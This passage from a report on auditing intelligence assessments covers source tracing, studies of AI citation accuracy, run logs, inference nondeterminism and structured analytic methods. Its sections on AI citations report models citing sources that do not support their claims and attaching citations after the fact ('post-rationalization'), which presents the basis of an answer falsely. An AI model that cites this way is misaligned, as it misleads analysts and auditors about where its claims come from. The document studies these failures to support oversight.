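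Within months they were using the material again. It appeared in the October estimate and then in Powell's speech to the United Nations. A division chief from the DIA's human intelligence service, who knew about the notice, attended two coordination meetings in the days before the speech. He later said he did not know at the time that the information under discussion came from this source.

Checking whether the informant was the subject of a fabrication notice would have caught the error, which splitting the text and comparing it with the report would have missed because the informant really had described mobile plants. The program would have needed a stable identifier for the informant on every report, a dated register of fabrication notices that used the same identifiers, and a list of the reports behind each statement in the estimate. An ordinary database query could then have revealed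 the connection that the division chief missed.

By 2005 the DIA was reissuing a fabricator's reports with the fabrication notice attached, and the CIA's director was working on similar procedures for all the agencies. But the commission found that the agencies still couldn't track electronically which finished products relied on which sources, so it was difficult to correct old assessments after a source was discredited. The endnotes that ODNI now requires provide much of this information. However, their identifiers are mainly for retrieving a document, and an auditor would still need to trace the document to the informant.

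The same lookup would have found nothing wrong with Curveball in 2002. The CIA and the DIA recalled his reports only after CIA officers interviewed him in March 2004. Until then, the doubts about him were in e-mails and conversations, and a program can only look up doubts that somebody has entered in the register.

### Counting origins instead of reports

Corroboration adds weight only if the sources are independent. Suppose a report of mobile plants is three times as likely to arrive if the plants exist as if they do not, and an analyst starts from even odds. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. If all three repeat the same informant, the odds are still only 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An analyst who treats the repeated reports as independent will be far too confident, even though every endnote is accurate.

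The source summaries that ODNI encourages should show which sources corroborate each other. A program can help by tracing each report's references back to an item with no earlier source, then grouping the reports by origin. These chains of references often break on the open web. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC with other public broadcasters, includes an example from Google's Gemini. When asked about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*.

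Secret reporting poses a different problem because agencies hide their informants' identities. Two agencies may pass on the same person's claims under different names, and only someone with access to the true identities could recognize the two names as one source.

Tracing would have correctly treated Curveball and the INC source as separate origins, since the CIA's post-war investigations found no evidence that the INC had directed Curveball. But it would have missed a dependence in the analysts' reasoning. According to the WMD Commission, the estimate's judgment that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production relied mainly on satellite images of suspicious activity at about 11 sites. The most important sign was a distinctive type of tanker truck. The images were separate, but they pointed to chemical weapons only if the trucks did, which the analysts wrongly assumed. After the war,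 imagery analysts concluded that the activity at one of the most suspicious sites was conventional maintenance and logistics.

Curveball also influenced the chemical judgment, although he had reported on biological weapons. A CIA analyst told the commission that the agencies had based much of their confidence about chemical weapons on their confidence about biological ones. An auditor who traced only the endnotes under the chemical judgment could easily miss Curveball's influence.

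### How often AI citations fail

In January 2024, Wu and colleagues asked five models 1,200 medical questions. GPT-4 with web search performed best, but about 30 percent of its statements had no support in any of the pages it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Models without web access often made up links, and only 40 to 70 percent of the links they gave worked.

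The broadcasters' study used journalists instead of an automated judge. In May and June 2025, 22 organizations in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers overall, with rates of 15 percent for Copilot and Perplexity, 24 percent for ChatGPT and 72 percent for Gemini. These figures cover more than unsupported statements, since 42 percent of Gemini's answers gave no link to a specific source. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led Gemini to cite sources it did not have. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, described many references as "ceremonial citations" that gave an impression of research but did not support the claims.

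AI models now invent links much less often, but unsupported claims have not become much rarer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, using a program to extract the citations and another model to judge them. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model. An auditor who opened a few links and skimmed the pages would probably have missed the unsupported claims.

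In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many times two of the models could call their tools. The table gives the share of cited claims that the sources supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Another possibility is that models make more detailed claims after longer searches, and detailed claims are harder to support. Either would be a problem for intelligence work, where an auditor also wants the search to have been broad.

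Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. It also cites another on which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions and the scoring. Onweller and colleagues, for example, count a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and score a claim as a failure if the judge is uncertain. Both rules may make the models look worse than they are. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are a better guide to the type of failure than to its current rate.

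None of these researchers ran the same check on human analysts' endnotes, so their numbers don't show that people cite more accurately. The numbers are still reason enough to check a machine's citations.

A machine's record has a clear advantage once someone has found a bad citation, because it can show where the error arose. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source research systems in which separate AI agents search the web, take notes and write a cited report. The researchers had logs of what each agent received and produced, so they could trace an error back by comparing each agent's output with its inputs. The Central Command investigators could seldom trace edits this way.

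In Nvidia's AI-Q, the strongest of the three systems, the researchers found mistakes in 3.8 percent of the extracts an agent took from single documents, 62 percent of the summaries of several search results, and 70.8 percent of the research notes. In the finished reports, the cited sources supported 58.7 percent of the statements that needed a citation. Of the faults, 84.7 percent came from the last agent, which assembles the report. About 30 percent of that agent's errors were claims that its inputs did not support. In the rest, the statement was supported, but the agent left out some or all of the citations or relied on material that had no citations.

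An auditor can often repair a missing citation from the log, but an invented claim has to be removed. The finding also suggests giving the last agent the original extracts instead of the notes. When the researchers did this on a larger set of questions, the share of supported statements rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. They used a model to check the statements, and its labels exactly matched those of human annotators for only 76 percent of a sample of 50 sentences. It agreed with them about which input passages supported a statement 75 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore check the model's diagnosis of a particular sentence before relying on it.

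### Citations attached afterwards

A citation can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent where a statement came from. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a document stating that the capital is Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document, or it may generate the answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches. The sentence and the citation are the same in both cases.

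*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also helped to cause the statement. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers first and finds a source afterwards. Some systems are designed to do this, writing the answer and then running a separate search for documents to cite.

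The researchers measured this problem in Command R+, a Cohere model that cites as it writes and was trained to answer from retrieved documents. They had the model answer questions using Wikipedia passages, then copied a few words from one of its cited statements into a different passage and ran the model again. If it now cited the altered passage for that statement, they took this as a sign that it was matching words instead of using the content. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

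These rates need a baseline, because a model might cite some of the passages even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, which tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The model cited the passage 79 to 90 percent of the time with the planted words and 100 percent of the time without them, so the high rate came entirely from their choice of passages. Something similar may have inflated the 55 percent for Command R+.

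Their main test avoids this problem by using passages that the model had seen but not cited for the statement, so the baseline is essentially zero. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the passage about Ledger was still available. The model cited the altered passage for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of statements across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a fourth set based on other web pages.

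Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

The researchers acknowledge a less worrying explanation for their results. The altered passage contained the words of the claim, and they had told the model to answer only from the passages, so it may have been following instructions. It is also unclear how far results from small or older models on trivia questions apply to intelligence. A model can't have learned in training what an agent reported yesterday, so it has less opportunity to post-rationalize a new secret fact. The risk seems greater for background and interpretation, such as a claim about how a foreign leader usually behaves under pressure.

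A citation added afterwards may do no harm to a decision-maker who only wants to know whether a statement is well supported, but it can mislead an auditor. If the statement actually came from the model's training data, the citation names the wrong source. If the training material later proves false, no recall notice will lead anyone to the statement. Dated drafts revealed a similar fault in the 2016 assessment's use of the Steele dossier. A run log can show that a passage was available to the model, but an auditor needs to rerun the analysis without that passage to find out whether the model depended on it.

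### What the reviewer gains from an automated check

Suppose an assessment contains 200 statements with endnotes, and the sources don't support 20 of them. An automated checker catches 90 percent of the unsupported statements and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Passed | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

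A reviewer who reads the 27 flagged statements will find 18 real faults, and will miss the two that the checker passed. A reviewer with no checker who reads 20 statements chosen at random can expect to find two faults, even if they never make a mistake themselves. They also have a fair chance of finding none at all:

P(no faults found) = C(180, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.11

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* statements from *n*. For finding individual faults, then, the checker wins easily.

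Random sampling is still necessary to measure how good the checker is. The 90 percent is an assumption here, and an agency could estimate it only by having people read some of the statements the checker passed. A sample of 20 from the 173 would include at least one of the two missed faults only about 22 percent of the time, so the agency would have to pool results from many assessments.

The example also assumes a rather good checker, which judges 94.5 percent of the statements correctly. Wu and colleagues measured only 88 percent agreement with doctors. A checker that caught 88 percent of the unsupported statements and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the rest would raise about 39 flags, more than half of them false alarms. The share of false alarms also rises when the document is written more carefully. If only four statements were unsupported, the original checker would raise about 13 flags,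 and roughly ten would be wrong. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may stop reading the flags closely.

The calculation gives every statement equal weight, but a fault in a key judgment matters more than one in a background paragraph. An agency could have a person check every key judgment, whatever the program reports, and use the program alone for the rest.

### What a passing check leaves open

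A statement that accurately cites a lying source will pass this check. Curveball did describe mobile plants, so an estimate that quoted him exactly would have passed. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), which concerns health information, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A program can do much of the checking for existence and support. Adequacy depends on things like an informant's access and motives, which somebody has to investigate. The check also starts from the finished text, so it cannot find a contrary report that the writer left out.

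Using models from the same family to write and check an assessment creates another risk. If the writing model takes running a red light as a sign of evasion, a closely related checker may well make the same inference and pass the statement. In the example above, suppose that 10 of the 20 unsupported statements come from misreadings that the two models share. The checker would miss all 10, plus one of the other 10, and so pass 11 unsupported statements instead of two. The reviewer would see 18 flags instead of 27 and might conclude that the assessment was better than usual.

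Researchers know about this problem but have not settled how large it is. Onweller and colleagues warn that an AI judge may favor its own output, and Wu and colleagues added 100 pairs from Anthropic's Claude to test whether GPT-4 did so. Hirsch and colleagues report a mildly reassuring result. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, found mistakes in 61.6 percent of the chapter sentences it examined from a system that used the same model to write them. But this shows only that a model can criticize its own family's work. The judge would not have counted errors it shares with the writer, and human annotators had checked its labels only on sentences from a different system.

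Using another company's model as the checker should help, although models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may share some misreadings. People could find these shared errors by comparing a sample of the statements the checker passed with the original reports, as long as they do so before seeing the checker's explanation.

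## Repeating the search and the model run

Checking citations can't reveal a report that the writer never saw, so an auditor looking for one has to examine the search. ICD 206 doesn't require a record of how a person searched, and the auditor usually has to rely on that person's memory. If a machine did the searching, the auditor may be able to try running the same search and model again from the run log. This works only if somebody saved what the rerun needs, and even then the model may write something different.

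### What the run log has to hold

Suppose an analyst in the driving case asks an AI system whether the subject knows about the surveillance. The system turns the question into searches and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes a paragraph. An auditor who has only the question and the paragraph cannot repeat the searches or the model run.

To repeat a search, auditors need the exact text of every query, with any filters on date or document type. Search software often rewrites a query before running it, so the log should include the rewritten version too. Auditors also need to know what the database contained that day. If the search ran on Monday and the record of the subject's convictions arrived on Tuesday, nobody overlooked it. To establish this without copying the whole database every night, an agency can record when someone added, changed or removed each document,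 then limit the repeated search to what existed on Monday. The log should also record the user's access rights, because two people with different clearances can run the same query and get different results.

The log should next record the documents the search returned, in order, including those the system rejected, and the rule it used to reject them. If the software passes only the top forty results to the model, the log should show which document ranked forty-first.

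For the model, the log must contain the full instructions, including any standing ones that the developer wrote and the analyst never sees. It must also contain the exact model version and settings, the versions of the software and chips that ran the model, and all the outputs, including drafts that the analyst threw away. If the model can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, the log must contain every call and response.

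The surrounding software should write these entries, not the model. A model's statement that it checked the criminal records is also generated text and may be false. An entry the database wrote when it received the query is much better evidence that the search was run.

Human reading leaves much less of a record. A database may log an analyst's queries, and overseers audit such logs for some surveillance systems, but nobody records which paragraphs the analyst skimmed or what they remembered from a report they read five years ago. A run log doesn't show what influenced the model either, but a good one shows what the search covered far better than anything analysts normally keep.

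### Searches that found nothing

The statement "We have no evidence that the subject has driven drunk before" is supported only by a search that found nothing, so there is no source report for an endnote to cite.

That sentence could appear in an assessment for several reasons. The search may have run and found no match. It may have failed, because the connection timed out or the user lacked access, and the software may have passed the model a blank result. Or there may have been no search. The text would be the same in each case, so an auditor could tell which had happened only from the log.

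Even a search that ran properly may mean little. Its value depends on how likely it was to find a conviction if there was one. Call that probability *d*, and suppose the analyst starts by thinking there is an even chance that the subject has a conviction. After an empty search, the chance is:

P(conviction | nothing found) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If the search covered every state's court records under the right name, *d* might be 0.9, and the chance of a conviction would fall to about 9 percent. If it covered one county and misspelled the name, *d* might be 0.2, and the chance would fall only to 44 percent. An analyst could truthfully write "no evidence" in both cases. An auditor with the log could see the misspelling, correct it, and search the records as they stood that day.

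When a search finds nothing, a log lets an auditor see how much searching was done. It won't stop anyone from reasoning badly about the result, as the CIA did when it took the inspectors' failure to find Iraq's mobile plants as a sign that the plants were well hidden.

### What agencies must cite and keep

ICS 206-01, which ODNI signed on December 2, 2024, is the American standard that deals most directly with citing AI. It covers public information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. Federal News Network reported that it also applies to all-source analysis and that it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. According to Pangea Research, the 2017 version did not mention AI. The new one requires analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. A compliance checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01*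 lists these details as the tool's name, its measured performance, the origin of its training data, the model version and the relevant parameters.

The standard's own example for generative AI, which Mason reproduces in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, is less demanding. Its source descriptor names a fictional platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader could type the same prompt, but the descriptor doesn't identify the model version or the documents the model retrieved. Other parts of the citation can supply the version and the date, but no citation has room for everything in a run log.

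Pangea Research explains that the standard treats AI tools as sources. This works when an analyst quotes a model's summary, but less well when software ranked the documents or suggested a phrase, because the analyst may not think to cite it. The standard was also written for public and commercial information, so it may not cover a model that only summarizes secret reports.

ICS 206-01, like ICD 206, requires agencies to keep a record of rapidly changing sources for at least one year, and Zubic notes that the period is longer for products such as National Intelligence Estimates. MeriTalk adds that agencies often keep their own products permanently but may keep the outside material they cite for a different period. If an agency counts a chatbot's answer as a rapidly changing source, it could discard the answer after a year but permanently keep the assessment that relied on it.

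Federal records law does little to fill this gap. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo to all federal agencies covered by Government Executive (2026), explains that using AI does not alone create a federal record. Whether something is a record depends on circumstances such as whether officials relied on it for a decision or circulated it. Search results that nobody used and audit trails that an AI system merely retains are probably not records. The law therefore gives the least protection to the rejected documents and abandoned drafts that an auditor would most like to see.

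A search that found nothing is more likely to count as a record if it supports a "no evidence" statement, because the agency relied on it. But agencies are allowed to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. If the run log is treated as intermediary, an agency could delete much of it on the day it finished the assessment.

The memo is no stricter about people's work, since it also excludes some uncirculated rough notes and preliminary drafts. Agencies may keep more than it requires. The memo gives the example of staff who answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government documents. Their agency may require them to save the prompts they used to search its files, in case it has to document the search in a formal declaration. Intelligence agencies could adopt the same rule for any assessment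 that reports finding no evidence of something.

They would also need to check their software settings. National Law Review, discussing evidence for lawsuits, warns that telling employees not to delete AI material may achieve nothing if the system automatically overwrites its histories and audit logs.

### Why the same instruction gives different answers

Suppose the log is complete and the auditor runs the model again. They may still get a different answer, partly because most systems choose words at random. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and the software converts these scores into probabilities:

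p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The software then draws a token according to those probabilities. *T* is a setting called the temperature. Lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at zero the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token. An auditor can also repeat the random draws if the log includes the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

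A temperature of zero should therefore produce the same text every time, but usually it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which engineers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

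The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In one of the company's examples, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, because the computer rounds away the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The engineers also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, added them in random order 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

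Thinking Machines found that the order in which a chip adds numbers varies because of how servers batch requests, not because the chip's thousands of simultaneous calculations finish unpredictably, as many people had assumed. When a server processes exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same output. But a server handles requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. It might process an analyst's question alongside fifty others on a busy afternoon and alone at night. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and every later token depends on that choice.

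The engineers fixed the problem by rewriting parts of the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical. They measured the slowdown on a smaller model. A job of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version, and 42 after they improved one component, or about 60 percent longer than the standard software. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from a company that sells AI code-editing tools, reports a slowdown of about 34 percent. The slowdown may have shrunk, although it will vary with the model and the hardware. An agency could save money by using the slower software only for work it expects someone to audit.

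Even with the fix, a different chip or software version can change the result, which matters for old assessments. The differences are not always as harmless as two correct descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed experimentally that the batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can all significantly change a model's responses. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. A rounding difference near the start could lead to different reasoning and affect the model's accuracy.

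### What counts as the same result

An auditor who reruns the system could require it to reproduce the text exactly, find the same evidence, or reach the same judgment about as often as before. These standards serve different purposes, and a system can meet one but fail another.

Reproducing the text exactly is the best test of the log. If the replay matches every character, the log almost certainly contains everything that affected the output, and the auditor can be fairly sure that nobody has edited the saved text. Exact replay also makes later experiments easier to interpret, because if an unchanged run never varies, any difference after the auditor removes a source must result from removing it. But an exact replay does not show why the model wrote what it did. If the model called the driving evasive because of an association it learned in training, every replay will repeat that description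 without revealing the association.

To compare evidence, the auditor repeats the search and checks whether the important documents turn up reliably. Some variation is harmless, since several reports may contain the same fact. But if the record of the subject's convictions turns up in only 12 of 20 runs, an analyst who runs the system once has roughly a 40 percent chance of missing it. The log of that single run would show that the record was missing, but not that another run might have found it.

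The standard most relevant to a decision-maker is whether the judgment is stable. Suppose an auditor runs the system 20 times on the question of whether the subject knows about the surveillance, with a different seed each time. It answers "likely" 14 times and "roughly even" six times. The observed rate of "likely" is 70 percent, but 20 runs is a small sample. A simple way to get an approximate 95 percent interval is to add two imaginary runs of each kind before calculating:

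r = (14 + 2) / (20 + 4) ≈ 0.67

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/24) ≈ 0.48 to 0.86

The system's long-run rate of answering "likely" could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 86 percent. If the system answered "likely" in 70 out of 100 runs, the range would narrow to about 60 to 78 percent. An auditor with only one saved run would most probably have seen "likely", and could have replayed that run perfectly without learning that the system often gave a different answer.

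The 70 percent describes the system's consistency, not the probability that the subject knows about the surveillance, and a system can be consistently wrong. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Under ICD 203, "roughly even" ends at 55 percent, where "likely" begins, so a system whose estimates moved between 54 and 56 percent would keep switching between the two terms. Recording the number along with the phrase would show whether that had happened.

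The analyst can also check what the six dissenting runs have in common. If they are the ones that found the convictions, the judgment depends on whether the search finds that record, and the analyst should improve the search and read the record. If all 20 runs had the same documents, the evidence may be ambiguous, or the model may be unreliable on this kind of question.

If the software always reproduces its text exactly, 20 replays will all agree, but their agreement doesn't show that the judgment is stable. The auditor has to vary the seed, and could also change the order of the documents or the wording of the question. The auditor should report the results of each change separately, because a judgment that changes with the wording has a different weakness from one that changes with the seed.

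Agencies should also save every run, including the ones the analyst didn't use. Suppose the system returns "roughly even" 30 percent of the time. An analyst who prefers that answer and is willing to run the system up to five times has an 83 percent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). If the agency saves only the run the analyst chose, the log will be accurate but misleading, because it won't show any other runs.

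None of this works with a human analyst, because they will remember their first answer. An agency could give the same documents to 20 analysts, but that would be expensive and would measure how much analysts differ from one another, not how firmly the original analyst held the view.

### What defeats a replay

Even with a complete log, an auditor may be unable to repeat a model run because the model is no longer available. Companies that host models on their own servers withdraw old versions, often within a few years, and inquiries can take longer than that to begin. The CIA's review of the 2016 election assessment came more than eight years after the assessment. An agency can avoid this problem by using a model whose files it holds, either because the developer released them publicly or because the contract allows the agency to keep a copy. It should also keep the software and a machine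 that can run the model. If the vendor won't hand over the files, the contract could require it to store retired versions for auditors.

The law doesn't clearly require any of this. Under the National Archives memo, commercial AI software that an agency has not significantly modified is probably not a federal record. According to PolicyRisk's summary of a statute on AI in the intelligence agencies, the agencies' policies must cover when to retire a model, how to track linked systems when a model changes, and what audit documentation to keep. Those policies would be a sensible place for a rule about preserving old versions. With or without such a rule, an agency that relies on a hosted model should do its repeated runs before it publishes the assessment, because it may not be able to do them later.

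Silent updates are harder to notice. A vendor may update a model without changing its name, so an auditor may unknowingly test a different model from the one the analyst used. Agencies can ask for a fixed, dated version, and record a digital fingerprint of the model's files if they hold them. They can also ask a hosted model the same test questions every week and look for a shift in the answers. One changed answer proves little, since the answers vary anyway, but a lasting change in how often the word "likely" appears would suggest that something had changed. The vendor may have changed the standing instructions or the search tool rather than the model, so all three need their own version numbers.

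Web pages change and disappear, so a saved link doesn't preserve what was on the page. ICS 206-01 tells analysts to cite the most stable location available, and Pangea Research recommends archiving a copy with a timestamp. The copy used for a replay must be the text the software received, because a website may show different things to different visitors, and a copy made an hour later may differ.

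Sometimes an agency has to delete data, for example because privacy rules limit how long it may hold intercepted communications. The run log can't keep a copy either, but it can record each deleted document's identifier, the date of deletion and the reason, so the auditor knows what is missing. The auditor can then rerun the analysis without the deleted documents. If the system still returns "likely" about as often as before, the loss probably doesn't matter much. If the rate changes, the judgment may have rested on something the auditor can no longer examine.

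Long runs by AI agents are the hardest to repeat, because an agent chooses each search after reading the results of the last one. A small early difference can lead it to entirely different documents. If a replay had a 99 percent chance of matching the original at each step, it would match an entire 100-step run about 37 percent of the time and an entire 500-step run less than 1 percent of the time.

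If the system saves the input and output of every step, an auditor can replay each step separately, using the saved search results instead of the live database. The auditor can then check step 300 even if step 12 no longer produces the same output. But this tests only the path the agent originally took. To find out whether the agent would usually reach the same evidence and judgment, the auditor has to rerun it from the original question several times, with the database restored to its state on the day of the original run, and compare the results.

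## Recording assumptions and what the analyst did with the machine's output

Even a perfect replay covers only the machine's part of the work. Suppose the log in the driving case shows that a model wrote "the subject drove evasively" and that the sentence went into the assessment. An auditor still doesn't know whether the analyst checked it, or whether anyone noticed the assumption that the subject was driving. Software can record what an analyst did with each suggestion, if somebody designs it to. Assumptions are harder to record, because a person has to notice one before writing it down.

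### Writing assumptions down

Analysts had procedures for recording assumptions long before language models. In a key assumptions check, a team lists everything that has to be true for a judgment to hold. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and whether the judgment would still hold if it were false. Involving colleagues helps, because the person who wrote a draft may be the least able to see its assumptions.

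An argument map is a diagram of how evidence supports a judgment. A common version, from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, separates the evidence for a claim from the "warrant", the rule that makes the evidence relevant. Unstated assumptions are often warrants. For example, running red lights is evidence that a subject knows about the surveillance only if people who run red lights are usually trying to get away from somebody. Writing that rule down makes its weakness easier to see. The map also has places for support for the rule, limits on the claim, and conditions under which the claim would fail.

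Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a third method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then asks how well each piece fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however much of it there is. The analyst therefore looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

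### A matrix for the driving case

Suppose the analyst has four source reports and wants to know whether the subject has noticed the surveillance.

| Source report | The subject knows | The subject does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance team: the car ran red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over | Consistent | Consistent |
| Court record: the subject has two convictions for drunk driving | Consistent | Consistent |
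| Colleague's account: the subject has seemed nervous all week | Consistent | Consistent |
| Intercepted call that night: the subject arranged to meet a suspected contact at their usual café | **Inconsistent, if the subject did not expect anyone to be listening** | Consistent |

The matrix favors "does not know" only because of the phone call, so the result depends on the assumption in bold. If the subject suspected a wiretap and staged the call, the last row fits both hypotheses and the matrix no longer favors either. The assumption that the subject was driving doesn't affect the result. If somebody else was driving, the first row drops out, but it didn't distinguish between the hypotheses anyway.

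A little arithmetic shows how wrong the assumption would have to be. Suppose the analyst starts from even odds and thinks there is a 40 percent chance of such a call if the subject doesn't know. Let *k* be the chance of the call if the subject does know. Then:

P(does not know | call) = 0.4 / (0.4 + *k*)

If *k* is 10 percent, the answer is 80 percent. If staging is a real possibility and *k* is 20 percent, the answer falls to 67 percent, which ICD 203 still calls "likely". Once *k* passes about 33 percent, the answer drops below 55 percent and is no longer "likely". An auditor who disagrees with the analyst about staged calls can see at once whether the disagreement changes the conclusion.

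The method has limits even in this small example. It treats each row separately, but the convictions matter mainly because they offer an innocent explanation for the driving, and a map would show that link better. An analyst who had never thought of a staged call would have written "inconsistent" in the same cell, without the condition. Analysts can also rescue a favorite hypothesis by assuming deception, as CIA analysts did when they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. The record should therefore include what evidence would count against the assumption. In this case, the surveillance team could look for it by watching the café.

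### Software that holds the argument

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the map and the matrix in a program that an analyst and a language model both work in. A model first extracts claims, evidence and warrants from a set of documents, and the program keeps that extraction unchanged. The analyst then builds an argument in a separate layer. The program records each element's source and whether it came from the documents or was added later. The model can propose additions, but they don't enter the argument until a person accepts them.

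One of the paper's demonstrations is an intelligence problem in which an analyst uses five public assessments to judge whether the United States can close its gap in the supply of rare-earth magnets within five years. In the matrix, most of the evidence fits both answers, because it describes how exposed the country is now. The judgment depends on how fast American or allied factories can expand, which the documents don't settle. In a medical demonstration, the case for a cancer drug rests largely on results in mice. None of the papers includes the step from mice to patients, and the program labels it as inferred. An auditor could use that label to find an assumption that no endnote supports, but an assumption that neither the person nor the model identifies will not be labeled.

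The analyst can also exclude a source and see how much evidence remains. In a legal demonstration, a lawyer excluded one inspector general's report, which removed half the evidence for a claim. Excluding a source this way is quicker than a full source-removal test but weaker, because the lawyer still remembers the report and may have chosen the remaining evidence with it in mind.

Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent argument on the screen is not evidence of sound reasoning. They showed the program to four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, in sessions of about an hour, but did not test whether it improves accuracy. One of the four, a data analyst, objected that sorting documents by hand was also how they came to understand them, and feared losing control if software did it. The objection is serious for intelligence work because an analyst who accepts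 a finished map may be less able to defend it to an auditor than one who drew it.

### Better judgment or a better record

The evidence that structured techniques improve judgment is weak. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in the competing-hypotheses method with analysts from the same cohort who used no particular method. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, a task with a correct answer. The trained group was better at assessing how useful each piece of information was, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate.

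Average error did fall, by 61 percent, when the researchers later adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be logically consistent and then averaged them across analysts. They couldn't have done this if the analysts had written only "likely" or "possible". A numerical record can therefore be used to improve judgments later, even when the act of recording doesn't improve them.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) coded the written work of 50 analysts, apparently from the same experiment. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps, so a completed matrix may lead an auditor to think the analyst followed a more thorough procedure than they did. There was also only mixed evidence that the method reduced analysts' bias toward what they already believed.

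Research under CREATE, a program of the agencies' research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), produced a more favorable result. Edwards (2017) reported in *IARPA Program Seeks to Build Up Analytic Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing-Based Platforms* that the program would combine crowdsourcing with structured techniques. Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020) then had groups of professional analysts write reports on such a platform. Raters scored the reasoning in these reports 1.37 standard deviations higher than in reports the analysts produced with their usual tools. This is a large effect, but the raters judged the quality of the written reasoning, not whether the conclusions were true. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the technique from the benefit of working in a group.

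Research on how experts make decisions may explain why the record improves more easily than the judgment. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defense ministry's laboratory, Dstl, describes research on experts such as firefighters and surgeons. Under pressure, they recognize a situation as similar to one they have seen before and imagine how a familiar response would turn out, rather than weighing up options. If experienced analysts work this way, a matrix will record an argument for their conclusion but not how they reached it. The argument is still worth having because an auditor can test it.

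### Capturing judgments as they are formed

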